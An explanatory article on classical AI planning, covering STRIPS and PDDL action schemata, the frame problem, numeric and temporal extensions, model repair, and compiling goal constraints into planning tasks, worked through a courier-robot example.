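# AI planning from logical goals and action schemata: how agents build, check and carry out plans

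## States, actions, goals and plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will achieve a goal, and in what order. A program that does this, called a *planner*, takes a description of the current state, a description of the available actions, and a condition that should hold at the end. It returns a list of actions. Because the inputs contain everything specific to a problem, the same planner can be used for warehouses, robots or puzzles.

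Classical planning is the simplest version, and most other versions relax some of its assumptions. It can be represented as a graph in which each point is a situation, each arrow is an action leading from one situation to another, and a plan is a path. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses the example of a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present from the post office and wrap it. His plan is a path of four actions: go to the post office, pick up the present, go home, and wrap it. Finding a path is easy if you already have the graph, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the graph's size.

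The size of this graph is a problem. If n parcels can each be at the post office or at home, the graph has at least 2ⁿ points, which is more than a million for twenty parcels. The plan, bringing the parcels home one at a time, is still short. Planners therefore work from a compact description written in logic and generate only the parts of the graph they need.

### The vocabulary

An *atom* is a basic statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment, such as at(Store), which means "the robot is in the Store". It consists of a predicate (at) and the objects it applies to (here just Store). A *state* is the set of atoms that are true at one moment. Any atom missing from the set is false, a convention that *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) includes in its definitions. A state that contains at(Store) therefore doesn't need to list the rooms the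 robot is not in.

An *action schema* is a template for an action. It has parameters, which stand for objects; *preconditions*, which must hold before an agent can take the action; and *effects*, the atoms that the action makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). Replacing the parameters with particular objects gives a *ground action*. A ground action is *applicable* in a state if all its preconditions hold there.

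One schema can represent a great many ground actions. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the example of a schema for loading a container onto a truck. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, this schema covers 45 million ground actions.

Applying a ground action a in a state s, where it is applicable, gives the next state s′ by this rule:

s′ = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

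To compute the state that results from an action, a planner starts with the old state, removes the atoms that the action deletes, and then puts in the atoms that it adds. Everything else carries over unchanged. This convention is one answer to the "frame problem", the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. Deleting an atom that was already false or adding one that was already true has no effect.

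Aiello and Georgievski write the rule in the opposite order, with additions first and deletions second. The two versions give different results only when a single action both adds and deletes the same atom. Suppose a robot could "move" from the Store to the Store, deleting at(Store) as its old position and adding at(Store) as its new one. Applying the deletion first leaves the robot in the Store, while applying the addition first leaves it with no position.

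The *goal condition* is a logical expression that the final state must satisfy. In the simplest case, it is a single atom. A *valid plan* is a sequence of ground actions in which each action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal condition. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives the same two conditions as necessary and sufficient for validity.

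Valid plans for the same goal can differ in quality. In *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, Nau (2025) distinguishes minimal, shortest and optimal plans. A plan is *minimal* if removing one or more of its actions always makes it invalid. It is *shortest* if no valid plan has fewer actions, and *optimal* if no valid plan has a lower cost. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, each of which is 1 unless the model specifies otherwise. An optimal planner must return an optimal plan, while a satisficing planner may return any valid plan.

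The predicates and action schemata together make up the *domain model*, which stays the same across all problems of one kind. A *task* is a domain model plus particular objects, an initial state and a goal condition. Adding ten parcels therefore creates a new task with the same domain model.

### The courier task

A robot has to take a parcel, p, from one room to another. There are five rooms: Store, Lab, Office, Hall and Garage. Two-way links join Store and Lab, Lab and Office, Store and Hall, Hall and Garage, and Garage and Office, so the rooms form a ring, with a short way and a long way round from the Store to the Office. The robot's wheels are dirty, and any room that it enters stops being clean. The domain model has three schemata:

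| Schema | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(x,y) | at(x), link(x,y) | at(y) | at(x), clean(y) |
| pick(p,x) | at(x), in(p,x), free | holding(p) | in(p,x), free |
| drop(p,x) | at(x), holding(p) | in(p,x), free | holding(p) |

The variables x and y stand for rooms, and free means that the gripper is empty. The atoms at(Store), in(p,Store), clean(Lab) and free hold initially, along with the link atoms. The goal is to make in(p,Office) true.

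The only clean atom in the initial state is clean(Lab), so the other four rooms count as not clean. No action adds or deletes link atoms, so the tables below omit them.

The short way goes through the Lab:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | at(Store), in(p,Store), free, clean(Lab) |
| 1 | pick(p,Store) | at(Store), holding(p), clean(Lab) |
| 2 | move(Store,Lab) | at(Lab), holding(p) |
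| 3 | move(Lab,Office) | at(Office), holding(p) |
| 4 | drop(p,Office) | at(Office), in(p,Office), free |

Before step 2, the state is {at(Store), holding(p), clean(Lab)}. The action's preconditions, at(Store) and link(Store,Lab), both hold, so it is applicable. It deletes at(Store) and clean(Lab), leaving {holding(p)}, and then adds at(Lab).

The long way goes through the Hall and the Garage:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
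|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | at(Store), in(p,Store), free, clean(Lab) |
| 1 | pick(p,Store) | at(Store), holding(p), clean(Lab) |
| 2 | move(Store,Hall) | at(Hall), holding(p), clean(Lab) |
| 3 | move(Hall,Garage) | at(Garage), holding(p), clean(Lab) |
| 4 | move(Garage,Office) | at(Office), holding(p), clean(Lab) |
| 5 | drop(p,Office) | at(Office), in(p,Office), free, clean(Lab) |

The moves on this route delete clean(Hall), clean(Garage) and clean(Office), but none of those atoms was true to begin with, so the deletions have no effect.

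Both plans are valid and minimal in Nau's sense, since removing any action from either would make it invalid. But only the four-action plan is shortest and, because every action has cost 1, optimal. An optimal planner will therefore always send the robot through the Lab. The final states differ only in the atom clean(Lab), which the goal does not include. Its loss is a *side effect*, and it is permanent because no schema in the domain model adds a clean atom.

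Even this toy task has infinitely many valid plans, since the robot can move back and forth between the Store and the Hall any number of times before starting the job. Leaving the links aside, the task has 17 ground atoms, and so 2¹⁷, or 131,072, sets of atoms that formally count as states. Most of them are absurd, with the robot in three rooms at once, for example, or holding a parcel while its gripper is free. The three schemata can reach only 50 states from the initial state. Nau notes that the formal set of states may include absurd ones, but that no plan reaches them if the initial state and actions are properly defined. The transition rule itself does not exclude them. If the modeller forgot to have move delete at(x), the robot would remain in every room it had visited, and the planner would use all those locations.

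### What the classical setting assumes

In the courier task the planner can compute every future state before the robot moves a wheel. Four assumptions make that possible.

There is one agent, so nobody else can move the parcel. The agent knows the full state. Actions are deterministic, so pick(p,Store) always ends with the parcel in the gripper. Nothing changes except through the agent's actions, so a parcel left in the Hall stays there until the agent moves it. Most textbook lists of assumptions go a little further. Nau's includes a finite number of states, no simultaneous actions and no explicit representation of time. In the courier task, crossing the Garage is therefore one step with no duration.

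Dropping an assumption changes what a plan has to be. In Bolander's example with a second post office, the father doesn't know which of the two has the present. No single state describes his situation, so he needs a set of possible states, and a plan whose actions depend on what he finds rather than a fixed list of actions.

Real environments often break these assumptions. Nau's slides follow a service robot fetching an object from another room and list what can go wrong: the gripper slips on the doorknob, the door is locked, a navigation error takes the robot to the wrong room, or somebody puts a different object on the robot, making the planned pick-up impossible. Somebody might also put the right object on the robot, which would make part of the plan unnecessary. Nau defends the classical model on the grounds that prediction errors are acceptable if they are infrequent and do no serious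 harm. The textbook behind the slides (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025) adds, in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, that such models are relatively easy to build and use.

That defence seems fair, but whether it holds depends on the agent's environment. A plan's validity can't settle this, because a plan is valid only relative to a domain model and an initial state. If either is wrong, a valid plan can fail at its first action.

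### Where the formalism came from

The notation comes from STRIPS, the STanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented as a planner for robots that navigate and rearrange objects. Their robot, Shakey, pushed boxes around a set of rooms. An earlier system by their colleague Cordell Green had treated planning as one large theorem to prove, which required axioms for whatever each action did *not* change. Fikes and Nilsson used the theorem prover only for questions about a single state, such as whether an action was applicable or the goal held. They computed the next state outside the logic, using a list of formulas to delete and a list of formulas to add. In one example, the program gathered three boxes in one place with the plan goto(a,c), push(BOX2,c,b), goto(b,d), push(BOX3,d,b), solving a version of the problem that Green's system had failed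 to solve. States in the 1971 program could contain arbitrary formulas of first-order logic, which made proofs slow. In a more realistic version of the box problem, theorem proving took about 50 of the 66 seconds. Later researchers reduced states to sets of atoms but kept the two lists, which survive in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, now the standard notation for domain models and tasks. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called STRIPS "extremely limited" and suggested that its severe simplifications were perhaps what made early progress possible.

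### Where learning enters

So far, a person writes the domain model and the planner searches, with no learning involved. In their 1971 paper, Fikes and Nilsson already wanted STRIPS to "learn" by turning solutions it had found into new, more general operators for harder problems. Current work uses learning in three places, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

The domain model can be learned from data. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) train a neural network on observed transitions, each made up of the state before, the name of the action and the state after. The action's arguments are not recorded. In the courier example, the network is given the label "move" and a transition in which at(Hall) replaces at(Store), and it has to infer both which rooms filled the parameters and what the schema is. The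 learned model may be wrong where the data were thin. If no recorded move ever entered a clean room, the record would not show that move deletes clean(y), and a planner using the learned schema would wrongly predict that a clean Lab stays clean after the courier drives through it.

Another is the search guidance, where the system learns which states look promising and the domain model stays as it is. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) considers classes of tasks that share a domain but differ in their objects, initial states and goals. It adds the goal to every state as specially marked atoms so that learned features can compare the state with the goal. Each courier state, for example, would include a marked copy of in(p,Office). *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) explores large language models as assistants to a classical planner. Bad guidance can waste time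 or lead a planner to a needlessly long plan or none at all, but it can't make an invalid plan valid as long as the planner still checks preconditions and applies the transition rule at every step.

Finally, a learned system can write the plan itself. *GenePlan* (2026) uses large language models to evolve generalized plans for PDDL tasks, which are meant to cover many tasks from one domain. When a language model writes out a list of actions directly, it loses the safeguard of step-by-step search. It can include move(Store,Office), a well-formed ground action, even though the courier task has no link for that move. The error stays in the list until the plan is checked with the transition rule.

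## Describing what the agent can do

The courier's move schema lists only what changes, and the transition rule carries everything else over. Early logic-based planners had no such rule, so whoever described an action also had to list everything it left unchanged.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in 1963 to describe change in ordinary logic. Every atom whose truth can change takes an extra argument for the situation in which it holds, so at(Store) becomes at(Store,s). Performing an action in s produces a new situation.

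Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, built a planner on this idea. He gave a theorem prover, QA3, statements such as "there is a situation in which the object is at d". To prove this statement, QA3 had to construct such a situation, and the construction was the plan. For an object starting at b, the plan was push(object₁,c,d,push(object₁,b,c,s₁)). The inner push happens first, so the robot pushes the object from b to c and then from c to d.

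The trouble is that an axiom about an action's effect covers only that effect. Suppose an axiom states that a robot moving from x to y ends up in y. Nothing follows about a parcel lying in the Garage, which for all the logic implies might have vanished. Ruling that out takes a *frame axiom*:

in(p,z,s) → in(p,z,move(x,y,s))

Green needed a frame axiom even to establish that a robot stays where it is when it asks for directions. With n actions and m changeable properties, the number of frame axioms can approach n × m. The courier task has three schemata and five predicates that can change (the links never do), which makes fifteen pairs. In seven of those pairs the action has no effect on the predicate, and each needs a frame axiom. Move needs one more for the rooms it doesn't enter.

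Using the axioms is more work than writing them. Green warned that the prover would have to prove every relevant condition again at each state of a candidate solution. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, called this a major disadvantage of Green's approach, because the prover also had to do this for properties irrelevant to the goal.

Fikes and Nilsson avoided both problems in STRIPS by letting unlisted atoms persist, but this works only if the atoms don't depend on each other. For example, whether box B1 is next to box B2 depends on their positions. Pushing B1 away deletes its old position, but "B1 is next to B2" would persist by default. Their 1970 design therefore attached to each derived statement a list of the basic statements it was derived from, so that the program could delete it along with them. Without these lists, a modeller has to add the deletion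 by hand to every schema that could make the derived atom false.

Ray Reiter showed in 1991 how to get a similar economy without leaving logic. His *successor state axioms* each cover one changeable property and list every way in which an action can make it true or false. For cleanliness in the courier task, writing do(a,s) for the situation after action a, the axiom is:

clean(y,do(a,s)) ↔ clean(y,s) ∧ ¬∃x (a = move(x,y))

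A room is clean after an action exactly when it was clean before and the action was not a move into it. Because the list is complete, the frame axioms follow from it, and the courier needs only five successor state axioms. The general form closely matches the transition rule for schemata.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, pointed out that this solves only the representational half of the problem. The inferential half remains, because a prover must still derive that each unaffected property persists. A planner that edits a stored set of atoms avoids these derivations, which is a good practical reason to use schemata.

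### Conditional and quantified effects

A plain schema has the same add and delete effects whenever the action runs. Edwin Pednault's ADL (Action Description Language), from the late 1980s, lets effects depend on the state. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, included this feature in the notation they designed for a planning competition. Suppose the courier gets a tray, and its wheels are only sometimes muddy:

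```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (link ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?y) (not (at ?x))
               (when (muddy) (not (clean ?y)))
               (forall (?q - parcel)
                 (when (on-tray ?q)
                   (and (in ?q ?y) (not (in ?q ?x)))))))
```

Question marks indicate variables, and "not" inside an effect means the action deletes that fact. The "when" clause makes the new room dirty only if the wheels are muddy. The "forall" clause moves every parcel on the tray.

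Unlike a false precondition, a false condition inside "when" leaves the action applicable and only prevents its effect from occurring. The manual by Ghallab and colleagues uses Pednault's briefcase example, where putting an object into the briefcase when the two are in different places is legal but changes nothing. In the sample task, the briefcase and a dictionary have to go to the office, while a paycheck, which starts in the briefcase, has to stay at home. Everything in the briefcase travels with it, so a valid plan must take the paycheck out first.

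Without conditional effects, the modeller needs one version of move for muddy wheels and another for clean ones. With k independent conditions, that can mean 2ᵏ versions. The compact form shifts the burden to the planner, and the PDDL committee expected few planners to support the whole language. Each domain model therefore declares the features it uses. PDDL also allows "or" in preconditions but not in effects, where it would leave the next state undetermined. (The part of PDDL that researchers now call ADL differs in some respects from Pednault's original, as *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog* acknowledges.)

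### A battery for the courier

An atom can represent "the battery is flat" but not how much charge remains. PDDL 2.1, which *PDDL2.1* (2011) defines, adds numeric fluents, which are numbers that belong to the state and that actions can change. The courier's move then becomes:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (link ?x ?y)
                     (>= (battery) (drain ?x ?y)))
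  :effect (and (at ?y) (not (at ?x)) (not (clean ?y))
               (decrease (battery) (drain ?x ?y))))
```

Suppose the battery starts at 5 units. Driving from the Store to the Lab uses 2 units, driving from the Lab up a ramp to the Office uses 4, and each link on the long way uses 1. On the short way the robot reaches the Lab with 3 units left, so move(Lab,Office) is inapplicable. On the long way the level falls to 4, 3 and then 2, and the robot delivers the parcel, so the five-action plan is now the shortest.

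If the modeller forgets the comparison, the decrease can take the battery level below zero and the planner will carry on, because PDDL has no built-in minimum for numbers. Numbers also enlarge the search, since the same arrangement of robot and parcel can occur at several battery levels. A recharge action with no upper limit would make the number of states infinite.

Plain PDDL has a workaround for small whole numbers. The modeller can make each battery level an object and give move two extra parameters, for the levels before and after the move. If every move uses one unit and the battery starts at 5, the courier's ten possible moves become fifty ground actions.

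### Actions that take time

PDDL 2.1 also has durative actions, whose conditions can apply at the start, at the end or throughout:

```
(:durative-action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :duration (= ?duration (travel-time ?x ?y))
  :condition (and (at start (at ?x))
                  (over all (link ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (at ?x)))
               (at end (at ?y))
               (at end (not (clean ?y)))))
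```

Between the start and end of the journey, the robot is in no room, so it can't pick anything up. The link has to last the whole time.

Planners often split each durative action into two instantaneous "snap actions", one for its start and one for its end. According to *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* (2021), this lets a planner handle tasks that can be solved only by running actions concurrently. For example, if a door stays open only while a second robot holds it, the courier must start moving after the holding begins and finish before it ends. No sequence of indivisible actions can represent that overlap. *PDDL2.1* defines validity for plans with durative actions by converting them into plans of simple actions and checking those.

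Umbrico (2019), in *Timeline-Based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty*, argues that concurrency and durations are crucial in real applications and favours timeline-based planning. The modeller describes how each component of a system, such as a rover's wheels or its radio, may behave over a period, and the planner fills in the timelines. This approach has succeeded mainly in space applications. PDDL 3 added constraints on the whole course of a plan, but they are part of the goal rather than the actions.

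### How much detail to include

Action schemata can have too little detail or too much. The modeller could replace all three courier schemata with a single action, deliver(p,x,y), and every task with one parcel would have a one-step plan. But that plan would not account for a full gripper or a flat battery. At the other extreme, splitting each move into turning, opening a door and driving would lengthen the short plan from four actions to eight. If three actions were applicable at every step, a blind search would have 81 possible sequences of length four but 6,561 of length eight.

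An action's list of preconditions has no natural end. A locked door, a wet floor or a person in the doorway could each prevent a move, and anyone can think of more. This is the *qualification problem*. A sensible modeller includes the obstacles that are common or have serious consequences and relies on monitoring during execution for the rest.

A modeller may not know whether an action has a particular precondition or effect. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) lets the modeller mark such items as possible. Each way of accepting or rejecting them gives a complete model, so k uncertain items give 2ᵏ models, and an item with no stated likelihood gets a weight of ½. Suppose it is unclear whether move requires the destination to be unlocked, and every room except the Lab is known to be unlocked. The short plan, which enters the Lab, works in only one of the two models,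 while the long plan, which avoids it, works in both. A planner that favours robustness would therefore choose the long plan, even though the detour might be unnecessary.

### Modelling errors and how to repair them

Uncertainty that the modeller has marked is easier to handle than a mistake nobody has noticed. Here are three mistakes in the original move schema, with the shortest plan that each allows:

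| Error in move | Plan returned | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition link(x,y) | pick(p,Store), move(Store,Office), drop(p,Office) | The robot drives into a wall |
| Missing delete effect at(x), when the goal also includes at(Store) | pick(p,Store), move(Store,Lab), move(Lab,Office), drop(p,Office) | The robot delivers the parcel but never returns |
| Parameters restricted to a type "public room" that excludes the Lab | pick(p,Store), move(Store,Hall), move(Hall,Garage), move(Garage,Office), drop(p,Office) | The delivery succeeds, with one unnecessary action |

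The missing delete effect is easy to overlook because the faulty model still gives the correct four-action plan for the original goal, in(p,Office). The error appears only when being in two rooms at once helps to satisfy a goal or precondition.

*A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) defines model repair as changing a given model until it satisfies a set of constraints. Repair may need far less data than learning schemata from scratch. If the only constraint is that a task must have a solution, fixing an unsolvable task is PSPACE-complete. If the modeller also supplies a plan that ought to work, deciding whether k edits are enough is NP-complete for ground models, which is still hard in the worst case but generally thought to be easier.

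Lin, Grastien and Bercher's method, one of those in the survey, looks for the fewest edits by solving a series of "hitting set" problems. Suppose the modeller forgot that move adds at(y), and supplies the four-action plan as one that should work. The second move fails because at(Lab) is false, so either move should add at(y) or it shouldn't require at(x). The drop then fails because at(Office) is false, so either move should add at(y) or drop shouldn't require at(x). The smallest set of edits that includes an option from each pair is the single edit of adding at(y) to move's effects, which is the correct repair.

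Plans that should work can't reveal a missing precondition, because adding a precondition never makes an action applicable. To find one, the modeller needs a plan that should fail, which a later version of the method by Lin and colleagues accepts as input. In the courier task, this could be the three-action plan that runs into the wall. Many new preconditions would block move(Store,Office), including free and clean(y). But the four-action plan must still work, and in it the robot makes its moves with a full gripper and enters an Office that isn't clean, which rules out both. The plan doesn't rule out link(y,x), the link in the wrong direction, because every link in this building runs both ways. An example with a one-way door would show which direction is correct.

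The obvious way to fix the missing delete effect would be to require that the robot never be in two rooms at once. Planners can already infer such exclusions from a model, but Bercher and colleagues knew of no repair method that could enforce one. A repair method can instead use a plan that should fail because move(Store,Hall) should be inapplicable after move(Store,Lab). The wrong parameter type is harder to fix, since the survey lists changes to a schema's parameters as future work. Almost all the methods handle only the simplest planning language, so they can't help with the battery.

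Even a repair that satisfies every example may be wrong. Most methods minimise the number of edits because that is easy to measure, but according to the survey, this might not give the best model. An edit that allows one desired plan can also exclude others.

Unlike these methods, language models can use the names of actions and predicates as clues. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses two kinds of prompt. In one, the language model receives only the flawed domain model and has to suggest likely single-edit repairs based on these names. The other also includes plans that must work and plans that must fail at a specified action. The word "link" might well lead a language model to the missing precondition without any example. A name is weak evidence, though, and a planner still has to test the proposed edit on plans.

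### Tool descriptions for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually acts by calling tools, which are programs that its developer makes available to it. A tool description resembles an action schema but normally contains much less. For the courier, it might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "move",
  "description": "Drive to a neighbouring room.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
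    "properties": {
      "from": {"enum": ["Store","Lab","Office","Hall","Garage"]},
      "to":   {"enum": ["Store","Lab","Office","Hall","Garage"]}
    },
    "required": ["from", "to"]
  }
}
```

Software can reject a call to move to the Kitchen, because that isn't one of the permitted values. It can't use this description to reject a move from the Store to the Office, because both values are allowed and the requirement that the rooms be neighbours appears only in the prose. The description also has no effects that a program could apply, so software can't calculate from it that the robot will be in the Lab after the first call, or that the Lab will no longer be clean.

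The tool's own code may well check for a link and return an error, but by then the agent has already carried out the earlier steps and is holding the parcel. With an action schema, a planner can find the same mistake before the agent moves. Prose has an advantage with the qualification problem, because a developer can write "don't use this on a wet floor" without defining a predicate for wetness. Whether the agent follows that instruction depends on the language model. Contracts on tools, as in the SOTERIA system, are one way to make such conditions checkable.

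## Stating the goal as a logical expression

Action schemata determine which states an agent can reach, and the goal condition specifies which of those states count as success. A planner checks the condition many times during its search, so the condition has to be an expression that a program can test. The planner will accept any plan that satisfies the condition, including plans that the person who wrote it would not have wanted.

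### Conditions on the final state

Most tasks use a conjunction of atoms, all of which must hold together in the final state. PDDL also allows "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). For the courier:

| Goal condition | Meaning | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| in(p,Office) ∧ at(Store) | Deliver the parcel and come back | Six actions, through the Lab both ways |
| in(p,Office) ∨ in(p,Hall) | Leave the parcel in either room | pick(p,Store), move(Store,Hall), drop(p,Hall) |
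| ¬in(p,Store) | The parcel isn't in the Store | pick(p,Store) |
| ∀q in(q,Office) | Every parcel is in the Office | The usual four actions |
| ∃x (in(p,x) ∧ clean(x)) | The parcel is in some clean room | None |

After pick(p,Store) the robot stands in the Store with the parcel in its gripper. The atom in(p,Store) is now false, so the goal ¬in(p,Store) holds, although whoever wrote it probably wanted the parcel to go somewhere. The goal with ∃ has no plan, because only the Lab is clean and the robot can't leave the parcel there without going in and making it dirty.

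Many planners rewrite quantified goals before they search. With ten parcels, "for all" becomes a conjunction of ten atoms, and "there exists" over five rooms becomes a disjunction with five branches. Combining the two can make the rewritten goal much longer. If each of ten parcels may end up in the Office or the Garage, a planner that needs a list of alternative conjunctions has to write out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them.

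A final-state goal allows any atom it doesn't mention to be true or false. Of the 50 states the courier can reach, nine satisfy in(p,Office). They differ in where the robot is and whether the Lab is clean, and the planner chooses among them only by the cost of reaching them.

The modeller can protect the Lab by adding clean(Lab) to the goal, which makes the five-action long way the shortest plan. But this works only because no action cleans a room. If the robot could mop the room it is in, it could drive into the Lab, mop it and carry on to the Office, also in five actions. The Lab would be clean at the end, which is no help if the dirt has already ruined an experiment. (Some methods try to protect unmentioned atoms without anyone having to list them.)

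### Conditions on the whole run

To rule out dirt in the Lab at any time, the goal has to cover the intermediate states too. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended PDDL for this purpose, so that a planner judges a goal against the whole sequence of states a plan produces. Four of their operators, applied to the courier:

| Constraint | What it requires | Which courier plans satisfy it |
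|---|---|---|
| always clean(Lab) | The atom holds in every state | The long way only |
| sometime at(Garage) | The atom holds in at least one state | The long way only |
| at-most-once at(Store) | The atom holds during at most one unbroken stretch | Both |
| sometime-before at(Hall) holding(p) | Before any state with at(Hall) there is one with holding(p) | Both |

The at-most-once constraint still excludes the plans in which the robot drives back and forth between the Store and the Hall before starting work. The short way satisfies the last constraint because it never enters the Hall.

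In English, that last constraint might be "never enter the Hall before holding the parcel". The PDDL version allows the robot to pick up the parcel, put it down and then enter the Hall with an empty gripper. If the intended meaning is that the robot must be holding the parcel whenever it is in the Hall, the right constraint is always (at(Hall) → holding(p)). Anyone translating such an instruction into logic has to decide which of the two constraints is meant.

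PDDL 3.0 doesn't allow one of these operators inside another. Linear temporal logic does. Its version for finite runs, LTLf, adds two basic operators to ordinary logic. Xφ means that there is a next state and φ holds in it. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ holds in some state and φ holds in every state before that. From these come Fφ, "φ holds eventually", and Gφ, "φ holds always". The Hall constraint becomes:

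G ¬at(Hall) ∨ (¬at(Hall) U holding(p))

On its own, the part after ∨ would require the robot to pick up the parcel at some point. The part before it allows runs in which the robot never enters the Hall.

Researchers designed temporal logic for infinite runs, and some formulas change meaning on finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the example of GFφ. On an infinite run it means that φ holds infinitely often, so it can require a robot to keep returning to the Store. On a finite run it means only that φ holds in the last state, so a robot that returns once, at the end, satisfies it.

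LTLf also can't express some simple patterns, such as a run having an even number of states. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer logic, LDLf, which can. Deciding whether some run satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete for both logics, as is classical planning. They prove hardness for LTLf by translating a planning task into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. The formula again needs frame axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged.

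### Compiling a constraint into the task

Most planners accept only final-state goals. A compiler can work around this limit by adding atoms that record enough of the past that the planner only has to test the final state. Suppose the courier's parcel starts in the Garage. The shortest plan has five actions: move to the Hall, move to the Garage, pick up the parcel, move to the Office and drop the parcel. The first move breaks the Hall constraint.

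The compiler starts by turning the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the states of the run one at a time. Here it has three states of its own:

- *waiting*: the robot has neither held the parcel nor entered the Hall.
- *released*: the robot has held the parcel, so it may go anywhere.
- *violated*: the robot entered the Hall too early, and nothing can repair that.

From *waiting*, the automaton moves to *violated* if at(Hall) is true, and to *released* if holding(p) is true and at(Hall) is false. Otherwise it stays in *waiting*. It never leaves *violated* or *released*. A run satisfies the constraint if it ends in *waiting* or *released*.

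The automaton reads the state *after* each action, but a schema's conditions refer to the state before it. The compiler therefore rewrites each test as an equivalent condition on the earlier state, a step called *regression*. For move(x,y) in the *waiting* state, the transition rule reduces "at(Hall) holds afterwards" to "y is the Hall".

Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, put the results into conditional effects. Their method uses an extra atom, valid, which is true initially and which no action can add. The courier's two relevant schemata become:

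```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (link ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?y) (not (at ?x)) (not (clean ?y))
               (when (and (waiting) (is-hall ?y))
                     (not (valid)))))

(:action pick
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?x - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (in ?p ?x) (free))
  :effect (and (holding ?p) (not (in ?p ?x)) (not (free))
               (when (waiting)
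                     (and (released) (not (waiting))))))
```

The initial state now also includes waiting, valid and is-hall(Hall), and the goal becomes in(p,Office) ∧ valid ∧ (waiting ∨ released). The robot can still enter the Hall too early, but doing so deletes valid and makes the goal unreachable, because no action can add valid back. Many planners detect this immediately, since they ignore delete effects when estimating the distance to the goal, and the goal is unreachable even then. In the best remaining plan, the robot goes through the Lab and the Office to the Garage, picks up the parcel and returns to the Office. This plan has six actions and makes the Lab dirty.

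This constraint has a shorter encoding. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes two compilers. One of them, LiftedTCORE, needs only one new atom, which records that the robot has held the parcel. A new precondition on the move action then blocks entry to the Hall until that atom is true.

### How large the compiled task gets

In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula (the exponent itself grows exponentially). Even an ordinary formula such as "visit each of these ten rooms at some time" needs an automaton with 1,024 states, one for each set of rooms the robot may have visited. Writing a separate constraint for each room requires only ten automata with two states each. Zaman and Neary compile each constraint separately, which keeps the total size proportional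 to the number of constraints as long as each automaton stays small.

Another way to save space is to write formulas about the past, such as "whenever the robot is in the Hall, it has held the parcel earlier". According to Sapienza University of Rome's *Linear Time Logic in Finite Trances*, logics that refer only to the past give an exponential improvement in computing the automaton.

The encoding also affects planning time and memory use. Zaman and Neary compared their valid atom with preconditions that block each violation, using robots that generate new grasps and trajectories while planning. In two environments, the blocking version ran out of planning time with only a few constraints, and in the third it exhausted its 3 GiB of memory before planning began. A blocked violation often has several alternative conditions, and the planner's translator made a separate copy of the action for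 every combination of them.

Blocking doesn't always fail like this. On 30 standard problems without generated objects, Zaman and Neary's compiler and three older ones solved every problem. One of the older compilers, TCORE, adds preconditions to each ground action separately. LiftedTCORE and its companion, LCC, which work on schemata rather than ground actions, solved 22 each. In one of the three domains, they handled at most one constraint.

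That fits what Mantenoglou and colleagues found. On their 280 problems, TCORE's output averaged about 21,000 actions, compared with seven or eight for the two new compilers, LCC and LiftedTCORE. Yet the planner solved 245 problems with TCORE, 246 with LCC and 238 with LiftedTCORE. The planner generates the ground actions anyway, so the compact output saved little work. They also report that TCORE did best on problems with hundreds of constraints.

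### Avoid conditions

A planner can check many safety requirements in each state without tracking earlier states. An *avoid condition* is a formula φ that must be false in every state of the plan, which is the same as requiring always ¬φ. The planner can enforce it without compilation by discarding any state in which φ is true.

Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, also tried to discard states from which φ has become unavoidable. Suppose the courier robot must avoid the Garage, and it can go from the Store to the Hall but not back. A robot in the Hall hasn't broken the rule, but it can leave only through the Garage, so it can't complete the task unless the parcel is already in the Office.

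Such states form a *trap*, a set that contains no acceptable goal state and that the robot can't leave without making φ true. One of their algorithms starts with all combinations of, say, two facts and removes those that break this definition until the rest form a trap. Another learns traps from dead ends the search finds. They also tried abstraction, grouping similar states and checking whether every path from a group to the goal passes through a group where φ always holds.

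They compared these methods with plain discarding and with three ways of compiling φ into the task:

| Method | Plans found (573 solvable tasks) | Proofs that no plan exists (290 unsolvable tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| φ in preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| φ as an automaton | 93 | 40 |
| φ as a derived atom | 152 | 65 |
| Plain discarding | 271 | 83 |
| Best trap method | 279 | 139 |

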